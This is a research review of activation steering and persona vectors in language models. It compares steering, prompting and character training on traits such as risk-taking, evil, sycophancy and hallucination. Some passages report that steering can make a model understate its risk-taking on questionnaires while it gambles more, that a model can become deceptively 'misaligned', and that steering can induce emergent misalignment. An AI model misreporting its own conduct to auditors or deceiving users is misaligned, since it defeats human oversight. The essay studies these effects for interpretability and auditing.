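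This test may be somewhat too strict. Risk-takers turn many cards in this game, so a direction for turning many cards may partly represent risk-taking, and removing it would then remove part of the intended effect. The two games can't show whether this happens, because the riskier choice is the larger number in both. A decision about how much insurance to buy would help, since the riskier choice there is the smaller number. Experiments that measure generosity in dollars need the same check.

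The questionnaire results could have a similar weakness. A vector built to agree with the Big Five Inventory's items raised scores on that questionnaire more than any of the steering vectors did. Some descriptions also closely resembled the questions. For example, one of the Big Five profiles describes a person who is "very enthusiastic, talkative", and the Inventory includes "is talkative". Kocielnik and colleagues accept that this is a reasonable objection to that method. But all three families that affected the questionnaires kept about two-thirds of their effect after the removal, so these shortcuts don't explain most of the change in self-report.

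The steered model's self-descriptions may still not reflect a changed self-model. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the 12 shortcut directions from the models' activations throughout processing, rather than from the steering vectors, questionnaire steering stopped working almost entirely. Removing 12 random directions left it intact. They suggest that the steering effect has to pass through the process that turns a judgement into a rating. They also warn that the removal changed the unsteered answers, so it may have disrupted that process more generally.

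### The number of cards or the state of the board

Own-choice vectors held up best in the shortcut test and had the largest effects on behaviour, but they kept only 7 per cent of their effect on the other game. One vector built from card rounds changed the score by 1.77 on the log-odds scale in the card game and by only 0.09 in the balloon game. This weak transfer counts against the idea that the vectors give the model a disposition towards risk.

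A general appetite for risk should have carried over better, especially between two games that both involve naming a number. The way the researchers built the vectors may explain why it didn't. They compared rounds in which a model would turn many cards with rounds in which it would turn few, and a sensible player turns more when there are fewer loss cards or the rewards are larger. The vectors may therefore represent a favourable board rather than a willingness to take risks. A steered model could turn more cards because it was treating a dangerous board as safe.

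That would change the model's decision, which goes deeper than inserting vocabulary, but it wouldn't change the model's character. Someone who drives fast because they misread the speed limit isn't a reckless driver. Researchers could test for this by asking the model, with and without steering, how likely the next card is to be a loss. If steering lowers the estimate, the vector has changed how the model judges the risk. If the estimate stays the same and the steered model still turns more cards, a greater tolerance for risk becomes a more plausible explanation.

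### Setting talk against conduct

Since some vectors mainly affected behaviour and others mainly affected self-report, Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them:

v = normalise[(1 − β)B + sβS]

The vector B changes behaviour, the vector S changes self-report, and both have length 1. The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and normalising brings the combined vector back to length 1. When s is +1, both parts push the model towards risk. When s is −1, the self-report part is reversed, so the model should take more risks while describing itself as more cautious. Subtracting the combined vector should do the opposite.

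Talk and behaviour changed in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases with s at +1, and in opposite directions in 77 per cent of cases with s at −1 (69 to 89 per cent depending on the model). Steering could make the models understate the risks they took about as easily as overstate them.

This would be hard to achieve if one internal direction controlled both talk and behaviour. B and S would then be copies of the same vector, so subtracting one from the other could weaken or reverse the overall effect but couldn't move talk and behaviour in opposite directions. The result was partly expected, because the researchers had chosen B and S so that each strongly affected one measure and had little effect on the other. The new finding is that both effects mostly persist when the vectors are combined. As β rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the rate of opposite movement increased from 66 to 87 per cent, but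 the average effect on the card game fell from 42.4 to 8.8 units.

Reversed combinations succeeded 14 percentage points less often than the others, with no difference in the Qwen model and a gap of 29 points in Ministral. They failed more often when B, used alone, also changed self-report in the same direction as behaviour. Self-report and behaviour are therefore somewhat connected, but too weakly for one to be a reliable guide to the other.

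Cases where a steered model understates its risk-taking matter most to anyone who audits models, because a questionnaire would make the model look more cautious when it was gambling more. Even without steering, the models' answers matched their behaviour no more often than expected by chance.

### Do separate directions mean separate traits?

Kocielnik and colleagues found that the vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. When they removed every direction in the self-report families from the own-choice vectors, the own-choice vectors kept 92 per cent of their effect on the games. This suggests that a model represents "being a risk-taker" and "taking a risk" separately.

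Perpendicular vectors don't always represent different things, however. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, whom Kocielnik and colleagues cite, found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code, and nobody would conclude that the model had 800 separate dispositions to do so. Two vectors can also point in different directions when they are added to the residual stream but depend on the same later processing. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions of other behaviour-changing vectors from the model's activations at every layer, own-choice vectors kept only 40 per cent of their effect on the games, although removing the same directions from the vectors themselves weakened them only slightly.

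The vectors' effects are stronger evidence that self-description and choice are separate. If a single disposition governed both, a vector that changed it should have changed both measures. The personality vectors changed only one. This could be because the models have no general disposition towards risk, or because they have one that these vectors failed to change. Testing nine methods doesn't rule out that another would change it, and the failure of a description-based vector is more direct evidence about that vector than about the model.

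### People fail the same test

People's answers also match their choices poorly, which is another reason not to conclude that the models lack a disposition. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on risk-taking from more than 579,000 respondents. The correlation between people's answers about their willingness to take risks and their choices in games and lotteries was about 0.1 or less. Answers to different questions correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, while choices in different games and lotteries correlated at only 0.20.

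Noise explains little of this. The games gave much less reliable scores than the questions, but differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well two measures agreed. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that the measures may capture different aspects of risk. A game is also highly structured, which can override a person's usual tendencies, and the result may depend on how good the player is with numbers.

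Yet people seem to have a general attitude to risk. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) found evidence for a stable general factor across 39 measures. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture*, which used the same data, this factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variation the statistical model explained. Seven narrower factors, including health, traffic and recreation, accounted for the rest. Scores on the general factor were stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between tests six months apart.

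The games contributed little to that general factor. Ralph Hertwig, who co-wrote the study, said in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that the factor rests on self-reports and on how often people take risks in real life. He thinks games clearly don't measure risk preference across situations. If a person with a stable taste for risk can play the card game cautiously, a steered model's caution in the same game doesn't prove that it has no taste for risk. The 7 per cent carry-over between games also seems to be weaker evidence against such a taste, because people's results in one risk task are a poor guide to their results in another.

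The comparison with people doesn't fully account for the mismatch in models, because the human figures describe differences between individuals, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues changed something inside one model and measured what followed. A closer human parallel would be a drug that made people describe themselves as daredevils but had no effect on how they gambled. We would naturally say that the drug had changed their self-image but not their appetite for risk.

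People also have experience to base their answers on, and *How people know their risk preference* describes them as inferring their preferences from it. A keen skydiver, for example, can remember having jumped. A model that answers a questionnaire in a new session has no record of any risks it took while steered, so its answer can't come from remembering them. This makes a gap between what the model says and what it does easier to understand than the same gap in a person, but it also makes the model's answer less informative.

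### Why altruism seemed to work better

Like the personality vectors here, Sun and Zhang's altruism vector came from responses that displayed a trait, but it substantially increased how much a model gave away. Altruism may be a more unified trait in language models than risk-taking. Also, neither seeking nor avoiding risk is obviously good, whereas developers train chatbots to be helpful and kind, so models may have learned to connect talking about generosity with acting on it more closely than they do for risk.

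The experiments differed in other ways, though, any of which could explain the different result. Sun and Zhang's moral dilemmas are much closer to a dictator game than free afternoons are to a card game. Their model also justified its decisions in writing, and they had no random-direction control. A fairer comparison would test the altruism vector on a questionnaire as well as in the games, with the shortcut directions removed.

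The October study tested only one trait, in models far smaller than the leading ones, and each model made single decisions instead of acting over many steps. It also took every answer from a single pass through the model, so the models couldn't reason first. That kept their own words from influencing their choices, but it may also have removed the reasoning through which a trait usually affects those choices. Tak and colleagues found that steering with emotions was often largely cosmetic until the model reasoned before answering. A thrill-seeking vector might change a model's choices in the card game more if the model could first think about the odds.

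## Which traits and concepts can steering produce?

Steering made one model much more generous, but in another experiment personality vectors hardly changed how much models gambled. The choice of trait may explain part of the difference, and several teams have compared many traits to see which ones respond to steering. Nearly all of them used an LLM to score the model's text, so their results mostly show which traits a steered model can sound as if it has.

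In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. They built a persona vector for each behaviour from contrasting prompts and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they prompted the same model with "You are" and a description of the persona.

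| Category | Examples | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | The Big Five | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirates, vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and formatting, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Steering had its largest advantage over prompting on hallucination (making up facts), where it scored more than 60 points higher.

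Bas and Novak conclude that steering is "a dispositional modulator rather than a propositional injector". In their view, a model represents traits such as neuroticism as matters of degree, which a vector can easily increase. Imitating Marie Curie requires particular facts, such as her discovery of radium, and they argue that a vector can't elicit these facts unless they have already been mentioned in the conversation.

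### Does the dispositional claim hold?

Bas and Novak don't settle whether steering gives a model a disposition, because they use the word in a weaker sense. They describe internal traits as changing *how* the model speaks, and they measured no decisions.

The steered model's failure with Marie Curie shows that its responses lacked facts, but it doesn't show that they lacked a trait. The prompted model scored well on public figures, so the facts must be in its weights. A steered model could have gained Curie's persistence and still scored badly because it never mentioned radium. A judge would have to rate character and biography separately to show whether steering produced the trait.

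Steering also seems able to bring up facts. Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge's toll though the user hadn't mentioned a bridge. Anthropic used feature clamping on a different model, and a bridge is a simpler target than a person, but the example suggests that failure to bring up facts may be a limit of averaged vectors at one layer rather than of steering in general.

Sounding like a pirate is largely a matter of vocabulary, so if steering mainly inserted words, pirates and other archetypes should have been among the easiest targets. Yet steering scored more than 20 points below prompting on them. Bas and Novak got a different ranking when they varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20. Archetypes and style peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Bas and Novak don't reconcile the two results, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the order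 of the categories.

It is also unclear how much steering contributed to the score of 90.8, because the comparison leaves out the unsteered model and chatbots are usually agreeable and conscientious even without steering.

### Traits that models express, suppress and resist

The 53-trait audit by Zeng and colleagues includes unsteered scores. They tested Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on traits from four areas and sorted the traits into three groups. *Natural* traits scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. *Steerable* traits started below 70 and gained more than 10 points. Traits were *intractable* if they started below 70 and gained no more than 10 points, or if the model wouldn't write the examples needed to build a vector.

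| Area | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical conversation | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable |
| General character and style | 3 natural, 16 steerable | 7 natural, 7 steerable, 5 intractable |
| Primary-school teaching | 6 natural, 2 steerable | 7 natural, 1 steerable |
| Work as an agent | 9 natural | 9 natural |

By default, the models expressed most of the traits that developers want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinical traits as desirable. Six of those seven, including empathy and admitting uncertainty, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was.

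Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models normally avoid. Hyperbole increased the most in both models, by an average of 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss. Impoliteness and hallucination each rose by about 40 points in Qwen, and sycophancy rose by 33 in gpt-oss. Some vectors reduced the trait they were meant to increase. For example, the humour vector lowered gpt-oss's humour score by 27 points.

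Zeng and colleagues infer that steering can produce traits that depart from a model's defaults but hardly changes the default traits themselves. The small change in default traits is partly a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points. Subtracting the vectors for default traits would be more informative, since it would show whether the models became less empathetic or less ethical. The audit also has no random-direction control, and gpt-oss judged its own responses as well as Qwen's.

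Both models were judged naturally autonomous, but from their answers to questions that described a situation and asked how they would proceed. Another team counted the actions of a different model, with 35 billion parameters, and found that it mostly asked the user questions until the researchers steered it towards autonomy. The results don't contradict each other, because the models differ. Still, a model can say it would get on with the job and then stop to ask for instructions, so steering may change a model's behaviour considerably even when an audit of its text suggests it already has the trait.

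The model gpt-oss refused to write evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues had none to average into a steering vector for the evil trait. They instead built the vector from a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to put finishing a task above honesty or consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6 at the best setting. The standard deviation was 44.4, which suggests that many responses were either very evil or not evil at all.

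The remaining refusals came from the model's written reasoning, which identified the response as heading towards harmful content and changed course, even though the vector was acting on every token. The vector changed what the model was inclined to write but left it able to judge the result. The model may have had an evil disposition that its safety training sometimes masked, or only an impulse. In either case, the reasoning kept the trait from controlling the answer, whereas a settled character trait presumably would have controlled it.

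Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of general traits. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than they did alone, and all 40 consisted of two steerable traits. These pairs included anger with evil and evil with sarcasm, which go together easily in people, so the cause is more likely too much steering than a conflict between the traits.

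### The Big Five

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered five models up and down on the Big Five traits, using vectors built from thousands of texts labelled as high or low in each trait. They asked the models questionnaire items as interview questions, and a GPT model rated the answers from 1 to 5. In Llama 3 8B, the gap between steering up and steering down averaged 2.64 points. An earlier study reported gaps of 2.6 for prompting and 2.7 to 2.9 for fine-tuning, though with a different scoring method.

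The average hides a lopsided pattern, which again depends on the model's defaults:

| Trait in Llama 3 8B | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Agreeableness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Neuroticism | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Steering made an agreeable model disagreeable far more easily than it made the model more agreeable, and it could add a lot of neuroticism but remove only a little. Steering failed more clearly on other models. Steering Qwen 14B towards agreeableness lowered its agreeableness score from 3.9 to 3.7, and steering the 8-billion-parameter Ministral towards neuroticism raised its neuroticism score only from 1 to 2.

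An interview built from a questionnaire mostly collects self-reports, which can change while behaviour stays the same. Bhandari and colleagues also asked about everyday social situations, where the average gap in Llama was about 2.1. This is closer to the unnamed-trait test, but the judge still read what the model wrote about a situation rather than recording a choice.

Other ways of using the same kind of direction work less well. *The Steerable Self* reports that adding a difference-of-averages direction raised Big Five scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer in small Llama models, but removing the direction from the activations had no reliable effect. If a model's ordinary extraversion depended on that direction, removing it should have made the model more reserved. Perhaps adding the direction can push the model towards a trait that the direction doesn't normally produce, much as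 the past-tense vectors gave correct answers without restoring the model's usual state.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. This is evidence against a robust disposition, which should partly persist when the prompt describes a different personality.

### Persona vectors before assistant training

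If steering draws on a pattern the model already has, that pattern might exist before the model is trained as an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for it in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies saved during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. These early copies can't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a malicious or kind character called Alex and had the model continue openings such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".

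Steering vectors that worked appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Their effects were three to ten times those of random vectors and of vectors built from the same responses with shuffled labels, so the vectors' size alone does not explain the effects. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining, after around 6 trillion.

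Vectors from early copies of the model could also steer the finished assistant. Later training weakened the effects of some vectors but did not erase them. The weakening was greatest during the stage when the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The findings mostly held in a second model, Apertus-8B, although its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

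This is good evidence that assistant training doesn't create these directions and that steering uses something already present in the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take it to support the idea that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training brings out one of them. It is less certain that what appears so early amounts to a character. After 0.22 per cent of pretraining, a model seems more likely to have learned the style of villainous text than how a malicious person plans.

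One of their examples, from slightly later in pretraining, supports this doubt. In the opening, Alex's manager asked whether a new process was an improvement "when it clearly wasn't". A sycophantic Alex would say yes. In the steered continuation, somebody tells Alex that it was an improvement, and his clients smile and love him. The judge gave this 79.2 for sycophancy, though Alex flatters nobody. Apparently the vector added a mood of approval, which the judge scored as sycophancy.

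The vectors also changed as pretraining continued. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In the fully pretrained model, evil vectors built from descriptions, dialogues and stories had similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each worked on the other formats. They also produced different kinds of evil, with the dialogue vector leading to more harm done in the name of ideals and very little sadism. "Evil" therefore seems to cover several related patterns, and which one appears depends partly on the examples used to build the vector.

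### What goes wrong under strong steering

Bas and Novak found that trait scores rose at small steering coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout this range, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. Larger sets of examples produced vectors that tolerated stronger steering, but the size of the difference between positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector would work (a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours).

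The decline at high steering strengths is hard to interpret. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests. At a strength of 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one met the criterion for misalignment. Only 63 responses were coherent at a strength of 3, and only four at 5. Misalignment could score low at both ends because weak steering did little and strong steering left almost no readable answers to score. At high strengths, the incoherent text would hide any disposition the model had.

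A trait score may fall only slightly when steering makes a model's output incoherent. In one example from *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the model wrote little but "just", "it" and "right" in varying order. The coherence score for that setting fell by 90 points, while the trait score fell by about 10.

Incoherent text can also get a very high trait score. In an example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Alex has to advise someone on influencing others without their knowledge. The steered model suggested killing them, then drifted into a story about a man who had just left prison and an old friend with a gun. The judge gave the response 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. This is close to lexical insertion, since the violence serves no purpose that Alex might have. A disposition has to connect a situation to a suitable action, so incoherence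 weakens the evidence for a disposition even when the trait score is high.

The same problem affects the comparison across 50 behaviours. Steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted responses averaged about 88 and 80. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may have favoured exaggerated responses over subtle ones.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects more widely. Its October evaluation suite covers 23 methods and 500 concepts in two Gemma models, and tracks eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. Side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent, and any activation steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall.

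Steering by subtracting averages, the basis of most persona vectors, did poorly. In the smaller Gemma model, it raised the expression of a concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. Prompting raised expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, subtracting averages raised expression just as much, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled.

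These figures concern concepts rather than traits, and the test tends to favor lexical insertion. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from responses that had to include the concept even if they made no sense, and they told the judge to ignore grammar and logic. But some side effects depended on the concept. Weak steering occasionally improved scores on a knowledge test, and reversing the vector removed the gains or turned them into losses, which a general disturbance of the model would not explain.

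Less coherent responses from steered models also tend to be less accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested feature steering in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The least coherent responses were correct 30 to 35 per cent of the time, and the most coherent 70 to 90 per cent. The correlation across individual responses was only about 0.3, so a fluent answer could easily be wrong. Izawa and colleagues found that drops in scores on standard knowledge and fluency tests did not predict when coherence would collapse, and that it collapsed sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed one.

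One remedy is to compare vectors at the same level of coherence instead of the same coefficient. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible coefficients until average coherence is close to a target, then estimates the trait score at that target. This would help explain why the Marie Curie vector scored badly. Its score should rise at a smaller coefficient if the text had broken down, but stay low if the vector never led the model to mention the facts.

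## How does a steered persona compare with a prompted or trained one?

Most people who want a chatbot with a particular character describe it in a prompt rather than steer the model, and companies that develop models can also train the character in. Prompted and trained personas are both useful standards for judging steering. If a steered persona is as easy to disrupt as a prompted one, there is little reason to think that the vector did anything deeper than an instruction would.

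### Prompts as evidence, vectors as prior odds

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* explains prompting and steering as two ways of changing the probability that a model gives to a persona. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering as a psychopath and an 80 per cent chance of answering as its usual self, the odds of the psychopath are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies these prior odds by a number that reflects how much better the evidence fits the psychopath than the usual assistant. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

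In this account, the prompt supplies the evidence. If it contains examples of the assistant answering as a psychopath, each one makes the persona more probable. A steering vector changes the prior odds instead, so it favours the persona by the same amount whatever the prompt contains:

log odds = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the log of the prior odds without steering, α is the steering coefficient, and a is the strength of the vector's effect. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ is their weight, and δ makes each new example count for less than the one before. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

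Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Let b be −6, a be 2, γ be 1 and δ be 0.5, which means that N examples add √N to the log odds. The probability of the persona is then:

| Examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Raising the steering coefficient from 0 to 1 adds less than 2 percentage points without examples, but 38 points after 16 examples, because the examples have already brought the model close to the point where a little steering has a large effect. How effective a vector appears can therefore depend on the prompt.

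The persona becomes more likely than not once the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−(b + aα)/γ)^(1/(1−δ))

With the invented numbers, that takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at a coefficient of 1, and 4 at a coefficient of 2. Steering away from the persona, at a coefficient of −1, raises the number of examples to 64.

The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with answers that matched the persona. They fitted the formula's four constants to the model's average answers at some steering strengths, then predicted its answers at the others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual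 probabilities. The predicted and observed numbers of examples needed to reach the halfway point had a correlation of 0.97. The formula also worked on a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

These correlations are impressive, though predicting a strength that lies between two known ones is easier than predicting a new persona. The formula also holds only up to a steering coefficient of about 3 for the three harmful personas and 1.5 for the other two. In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

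The test does rule out the simplest kind of lexical insertion. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely would have improved the results on one half and worsened them on the other. But asking a model whether it would say something is a questionnaire, so the formula describes self-report. The researchers call the probability a "belief", but the experiment doesn't show that a model with a strong belief in its own psychopathy would treat anyone worse.

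Examples in a prompt can outweigh a steering vector. When the researchers steered Llama away from a persona, enough examples in the prompt still brought the persona back, and with long prompts the model answered in character at nearly every steering strength. They didn't try steering a model towards psychopathy and giving it examples of kindness, but the formula implies that enough examples would outweigh the vector there too. That would fit the earlier finding that explicit personality cues in a prompt override steering vectors.

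### How a prompt's effect varies between tokens

The prior-odds account treats a vector as a constant push. *Steer Like the LLM* measured the push that a prompt gives inside the model and found that it is far from constant. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic and saved its reply. They then ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token:

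Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Δᵢ is what the instruction contributes to hᵢ, the residual stream at token i. Its length varied from large at some tokens to close to zero at others, whereas it would stay about the same throughout the reply if a prompt worked like an ordinary steering vector. In sample replies from Llama 3.2 3B, Δᵢ was consistently larger at sentence breaks and at points where the reply could turn either sycophantic or neutral.

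One of these replies answers a user who complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial. The model has to choose early on whether to agree, and later whether to praise the user for noticing. Between those points, it is mostly finishing phrases it has already begun. A constant vector pushes equally hard throughout, so if it is strong enough to change a choice, it may also be strong enough to garble the words around it. That would help explain why steered text loses coherence so easily.

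The researchers therefore let the strength depend on the token:

h ← h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + c)

The function λ computes the steering strength from the activations and is zero wherever w · h + c is negative. The researchers trained w, c and the vector v together to make the steered activations resemble the prompted ones, using only replies in which the prompt had worked. They built one version that steers at a single layer and another that steers at every layer.

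The table compares these methods by their average scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, as rated by an LLM judge. Each steering vector's strength was set so that the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate prompts, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
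| Token-by-token version, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate prompts, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-by-token version, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The standard persona vector, the difference between average activations at one layer, scored less than half as high as a prompt in all three models. Vectors trained to imitate prompts at every layer matched or beat the prompt in most cases. So when steering fails to produce a trait that a prompt produces easily, the cause may be a crude vector rather than steering itself.

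Varying the steering strength from token to token improved results by 9 to 25 points when the vectors acted at one layer, but made little difference when they acted at every layer. The researchers suggest that later layers can redistribute the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens. Most of the improvement over ordinary persona vectors came from training the vectors and applying them at more layers.

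The ranking changed with the task. AxBench scores how well a model works a given concept into fluent, relevant answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. The best imitating vectors scored 0.87 in a small Gemma model and 1.12 in a larger one, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompts and 0.64 and 0.60 for a standard form of LoRA fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is evidently not always the strongest method, although AxBench rewards a model for mentioning the concept and therefore also rewards inserting vocabulary.

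Prompts beat every vector on format instructions, such as dividing a response into three sections, in two of four models, by 14 percentage points in the largest one. One difficulty is that a vector for "use several sections" doesn't encode the number three. Bas and Novak had similar trouble steering a model to sound like Marie Curie, where the target was a set of particular facts. Combining a prompt with steering improved compliance over the prompt alone but made responses somewhat less coherent.

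*Steer Like the LLM* also compared the internal states that the methods produce. Adding an ordinary vector at a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted state than no steering did, though later layers reduced the difference. The token-by-token vectors, added at every layer, came much closer to the prompted state. From layer 10 onwards in Llama 3.2 3B, they reproduced the effect of a sycophancy prompt more closely than a differently worded sycophancy prompt did.

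These results suggest that better steering vectors can avoid a problem Shih and colleagues had found, in which a vector produces the right answer without restoring the model's usual state. But a vector that copies a prompt so closely presumably copies its limitations too. Persona prompts can change a model's questionnaire answers while barely changing its behaviour, and a vector that imitates such a prompt exactly should do the same.

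### What a prompted model represents as true

A model that plays a scholar from the year 1500 will make claims that it would normally label false. It may only be imitating such a scholar's statements, or the persona may have changed what the model represents as true. Researchers study this with truth probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether it represents a statement as true or false.

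Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, gave this persona to models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and tested them on falsehoods that people believed in 1500. The models called 3 to 6 per cent of these true without the persona and 41 to 89 per cent true with it. The persona also moved the truth probes' readings towards "true". On their own, these results would suggest that the prompt changed the models' beliefs, which then changed their answers.

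Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the activations, which shrank the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent. The effect should have largely disappeared if the answers had depended on those directions. A second probe, placed where the model gives its answer, matched the answers closely (correlations of 0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. Something else that the persona adds to the activations must produce most of the answers. Ghosh is confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and these probes could miss a representation of truth that isn't a simple direction.

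The same caution applies to persona vectors. A direction can rise and fall with a trait and still do little to cause it.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed and false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both kinds of statement are false today, so a probe that tracks only present-day truth should score them alike.

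Prompting made the model identify itself as the right person every time. The probe scored falsehoods that the person would have believed as somewhat closer to true than other falsehoods, but still far from true. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes what a model says but has little effect on what it represents as true. Ghosh reports a clearer shift in what the model represents as true, perhaps because the two studies used different models, statements and ways of scoring the probe. On either account, a prompted persona's false answers don't depend mainly on such a shift.

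### Telling the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues compared prompting, steering and character training by giving 11 personas to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some personas were mainly styles, such as sarcastic, poetic and mathematical. Others involved values, including a loving persona, one devoted to human flourishing, and a "misaligned" one that hides harm in advice that seems helpful.

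Their character training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, a larger model reads a description of the persona and answers a set of requests in character. A smaller model answers the same requests without the description. The researchers then train the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers to its own, leaving the description out of the training data so that the persona doesn't depend on it.

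The second stage, introspection, trains the model further on text it generated about itself after the first stage. This text consists of 10,000 reflections, such as a diary entry about its values or a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The training is meant to teach details that the original description left out. For instance, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

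To steer each model, the researchers had it respond to "please talk about anything" with and without the persona description. They took the main direction of difference between the two sets of activations and added it at every layer in roughly the middle three-quarters of the model. They chose the steering coefficients by hand, settling on 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

They then told each model to drop its role and checked whether a classifier could still recognise the persona. Prompted personas were the easiest to remove, and the model often returned to being the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering preserved personas much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Character-trained models kept their personas best on average, and they kept them better with the introspection stage than with distillation alone.

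Adding introspection to distillation helped more in the test where an unmodified model writes the first reply and the trained model continues. A score of 1 means the classifier identified every persona correctly. Models trained with both stages scored 0.95 in Llama, 0.86 in Qwen and 0.95 in Gemma, while models trained with distillation alone scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The models trained with distillation alone more often continued as an ordinary assistant. The researchers did not run this test on steered or prompted models.

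Trained models also wrote more coherently. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the character-trained reply, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the two replies was reversed.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |

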